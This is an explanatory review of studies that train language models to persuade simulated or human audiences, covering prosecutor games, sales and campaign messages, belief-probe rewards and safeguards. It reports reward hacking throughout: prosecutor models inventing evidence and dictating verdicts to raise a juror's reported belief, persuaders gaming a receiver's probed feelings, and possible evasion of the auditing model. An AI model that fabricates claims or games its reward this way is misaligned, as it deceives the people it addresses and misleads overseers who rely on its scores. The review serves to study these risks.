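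In one case, about the theft of a sailor's bag, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The video could not have existed, because the court records end in 1913. The prosecutor also told the juror that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt "to over 90%". The reward is the number the juror reports next, so training would naturally reinforce naming a high number. It is hard to say whether such a sentence changes the juror's view of the case or only the number it reports.

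The prosecutors' prompt asked them to be honest, but the juror's instructions made lying effective. The juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and the stubborn juror was also told to demand specific, well-supported proof. An invented note satisfies both instructions. The juror couldn't see the evidence list, and no defense lawyer responded to the prosecutor's claims.

Honest arguments could also have earned a high reward. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 games to find which strategies were associated with larger shifts in belief, controlling for the case, the prompt and the prosecutor model. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's conclusion had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. These are correlations, so they don't show how much any one strategy contributed.

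The tendency to invent claims carried over to two games the models had not trained on. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. The larger prosecutor model's invented claims more than doubled in both games.

Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked models at different stages of training whether the same invented claims were true, those at later stages accepted more of them as real evidence. The models made this error more often when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. A campaign that trained such a system might therefore get false claims from it even if the system could not identify them as false.

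The study had no human receivers, which limits some of its results more than others. The prosecutor's text contains the same number of invented claims whoever reads it, so the study does show that rewarding reported belief can make a model much less truthful. The shift of 0.86 was measured in one model following unusual instructions. The trade-off between persuasion and honesty looked similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, so it isn't specific to the Qwen juror. But the study can't show how far a real jury would move, and Chen and colleagues found that models and people barely agree on which arguments change minds. People might believe invented evidence unless they can check it, in which case they might hold it against the prosecutor.

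### Which remedies made the prosecutors more honest

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were allowed and which were forbidden. Before training, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Having the models first learn from honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini reduced it by 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. Most of this benefit disappeared once training for belief shift began. The prosecutors sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their written reasoning and then used them in the speech.

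Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden strategy used in a game, so using three kinds cancelled out the largest possible gain with the stubborn juror. The table shows the changes over 200 training steps, with the instructions kept in the prompt throughout.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden strategies, penalty only** | −57% | −55% |
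| **Forbidden strategies, honest examples and penalty** | −72% | −61% |
| **Belief shift, penalty only** | +27% | +26% |
| **Belief shift, honest examples and penalty** | +31% | +49% |

Training the models to be honest slowed their gains in persuasiveness. Without the penalty or the extra instructions, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one in half as many steps. The penalty worked better against coercion, such as dictating the verdict, than against false or distorted evidence.

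After being trained to recognize invented evidence, the prosecutors did so almost perfectly, but they used forbidden strategies about as often as before. Evidently, being able to recognize a false claim doesn't stop a model from making it when false claims are rewarded.

The measurements have a weakness because the same model played the juror, counted the forbidden strategies and decided the penalties. If it misclassified an invented detail as real evidence, the detail could persuade the juror and also escape the audit. A prosecutor trained against the penalty could therefore learn to use inventions that this model misses. Computer science doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (kappa 0.81). This is reassuring because some of the games came from prosecutors trained with the penalty. However, none came from the prosecutors trained on belief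 shift alone, so nobody directly checked the count of six inventions per game.

### Sellers, candidates and influencers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini chose between them 20 times, each time in the role of a different person. Some of these people were film characters, including a voter based on Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

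The table shows results for the second method. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons with its untrained version. "Invented numbers" are figures that weren't in the source text. El and Zou count them as disinformation.

| | Gain with the simulated audience | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Llama** | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
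| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 points | Invented numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 4.9 points | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 7.5 points | Invented numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 2.4 points | Invented numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's headline figures sound more dramatic because they are relative. The 14% increase in misrepresentation is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6%, or three or four more misleading pitches among 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs that 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The increase in Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers, from about 17 to 49, is much stronger evidence, although Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task.

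The harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win, and misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average, but invented numbers in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

Unlike Wei and colleagues, El and Zou tested one of their models on people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same share as in the simulation. The result is less certain than the statistical test implies, because the test treats the 925 choices as independent even though the same people and products recur. Still, it is fair evidence that the model's gains were not confined to the simulated customers.

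Deception can't explain much of that gain, though. If 2.6% of the 49 pitches were misleading, that would be about one pitch. Even if every participant had chosen it, the overall preference would have risen by only about one percentage point. The trained model seems to have become slightly better at writing appealing pitches, and perhaps slightly less accurate. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy, without spending any money. El and Zou note that training on real users might produce less fabrication, because users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize false claims.

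### Rewarding a simulated receiver's beliefs

The juror in the Old Bailey games stated its belief openly. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, the reward comes partly from answers that never enter the conversation. A model plays someone with a hidden reason to resist, such as a doctor who helped pioneer the protocol that the persuader wants to replace. After each reply, the software copies the conversation and asks the receiver three yes-or-no questions in the copy: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. For each question:

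belief score = probability of "yes" − probability of "no"

The average score ranges from −1 to 1, and the persuader, Qwen3-4B, earns a reward when the score rises. It also earns a reward at the end for the receiver's decision and for a judge's rating of its strategy. With a moderate weight on the belief scores, the receiver fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% without the belief scores. The best untrained persuader, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8%.

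Doubling the weight on the belief scores reduced acceptance to 30.0%, though the receiver's final belief score stayed about the same. When the belief scores were the only reward, full acceptance was 19.2%, and far more conversations ended in conditional agreement. The persuader had learned to make the receiver seem to feel understood and open without getting it to agree, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the best weight could differ in another run.

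The researchers then tested the persuader in 60 of the scenarios on receivers it had not trained with. It won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of these scenarios and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%, compared with 52% from Qwen3-14B, the receiver used in training. It beat the untrained persuaders with all three receivers, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular model. However, all three receivers had the same written procedure for deciding when to accept, reject or end a conversation. The persuader may have learned to satisfy that procedure, which no human receiver follows.

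The persuader's learned approach looks fairly benign. It opened roughly 80% of conversations with questions about the receiver's concerns, then moved on to practical plans and requests for a decision. But nothing in the reward discouraged pressure or false promises, and the researchers have not tested the persuader on people.

### Persuasion trained on people's attitudes

In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used people both to build the reward and to test the result. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference between the final ratings of people who talked with it and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

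The reward model was the version of GPT-4o described earlier, which was trained on people's ratings to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. It determined which of the persuader's replies people saw, without changing the persuader.

The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to persuaders with and without this selection. For two open Llama models, the selection added 2.3 points to the effect on people's ratings. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, equal to that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

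Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which was not significant. The winner's curse may partly explain this, since some of those conversations may have been selected because they scored well by luck, and imitating them teaches a model nothing about persuasion.

In a follow-up one month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This makes it less likely that participants had just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but doesn't rule it out.

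Selecting replies for persuasion also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The link between persuasion and inaccuracy was stronger across the whole study. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model expected to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. These conversations also contained about four times as many claims.

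The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. Its effect was 0.7 points lower, and the uncertainty range extends to a gain of only about 0.3 points. The test was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More persuasive conversations contained more claims, both accurate and inaccurate, and after adjusting for the total, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion. The most likely explanation is that people respond to a large number of apparent facts, and models make more mistakes when they have to produce so many.

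The accuracy figures also come from a language model, GPT-4o with web search, which rated 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, but one version of GPT-4o wrote all of those messages. If GPT-4o made more errors when rating other models' claims, some of the differences in accuracy would be wrong.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reached a different conclusion about which kind of training works. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The starting point was a Llama model trained on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over that model. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer arguments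 that had changed people's attitudes more, added only 0.03.

That last stage resembles the selection that worked for Hackenburg and colleagues, but it used pairs of arguments on the same claim that had been followed by different changes in ratings. Such changes are noisy, so many of the arguments treated as better may not have been. The study also had far fewer conversations than Hackenburg and colleagues did, which could have made this problem worse.

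### Which outcome each study demonstrates

| | Did training increase false claims? | Did the trained persuader work better on people? |
|---|---|---|
| **Wei and colleagues** | Yes, greatly | Not tested |
| **El and Zou** | Often, usually by little | Yes, for sales pitches |
| ***Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*** | Main results cover acceptance, not honesty | Not tested |
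| **Hackenburg and colleagues** | Yes, slightly, in Llama models | Yes |

Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to demonstrating real persuasion by dishonest means. People's attitudes moved further and the messages contained more falsehoods, but the evidence suggests the falsehoods were mostly a side effect. The Old Bailey experiment also found dishonesty, but it had no human participants.

No study in the table demonstrates persuasion that works only on the receiver model. Such a study would need a persuader that improves against the model but not with people. The one persuader that went from a simulated audience to a human one did about equally well with both. There are still warning signs, such as the program that moved simulated receivers by repeating that a proposition was true.

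None of these experiments could have shown a model misreading people's responses, because their rewards came from simulated receivers or from people's own ratings. A limited search of research papers found no experiment in which a model labeled the public's posts or replies and those labels served as the reward. The search did not cover news reports or commercial systems, and a campaign could run such a system without publishing anything. For now, the ways a persuader might learn to cause labeling errors are predictions.

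An experiment could test fairly directly why a model's labels differ from participants' own ratings. Researchers would train one chatbot on the model's labels of what participants write and another on participants' ratings, then compare both with a control group. Suppose the labels show that the first chatbot raised support by 12 points, while participants' ratings imply five. Human coders could then read the same replies without seeing the labels. If they also find 12 points, people wrote things more supportive than they believed, but if they find five, the model misread the replies. If the gap between labels and ratings widened during training, that would show that the first chatbot was learning to produce it.

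### Safeguards and how far researchers have tested them

The simplest protection is a measure that plays no part in the reward. In the Old Bailey games, the reward rose smoothly while a separate audit revealed the inventions. Once the researchers used the audit's results as a penalty, the audit was no longer separate and they needed a new check, which the doctoral students partly provided. Hackenburg and colleagues used new participants' ratings as their separate measure of persuasion.

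Randomized control groups are well tested. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2025 that randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, or to watch a video on an unrelated topic. But a control group doesn't remove labeling errors that the persuader causes. If the labeling model overstates support by seven points among people who talked to the chatbot and by one point in the control group, the estimated effect is six points too high.

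People can also leave an experiment because of the message. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, and the rate differed somewhat across conditions. The results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. A campaign that measured only the people who kept replying would not have this check.

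Regular attitude surveys are the least tested of these safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model once and did not update it as the persuader changed. No study here trained a persuader over several rounds with a new survey after each. Cost may be one reason. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for initial attitudes, reliably detecting a gain of 2.3 points takes about 1,200 people in each of two groups, and detecting a gain of 0.8 points takes nearly 10,000 per group. Smaller surveys could still catch a large false gain, such as a system reporting a 12-point shift when attitudes have moved by two points.

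Evaluating a persuader with a different model from the one used for its reward is much cheaper than testing it with people. The prosecutors and the persuader trained on probed beliefs both faced receivers they had not trained with, and the results did not collapse in either case. But models share some errors, so passing this test is weaker evidence than passing a test with people. El and Zou's sales pitches are the only case here in which a gain with simulated receivers can be compared with a human result. The two matched closely, but one match doesn't show how often simulated and human results would agree.

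Even a perfect measure of persuasion would give a high score to a lie that persuaded people. Developers therefore need to check honesty separately and include it in the reward, and the penalties that Wei and colleagues tested are the best evidence that this can help. Companies can also refuse to train persuaders. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it accepted the sales and social media versions. The refusal did not prevent the election experiment, because the researchers ran it on open models.
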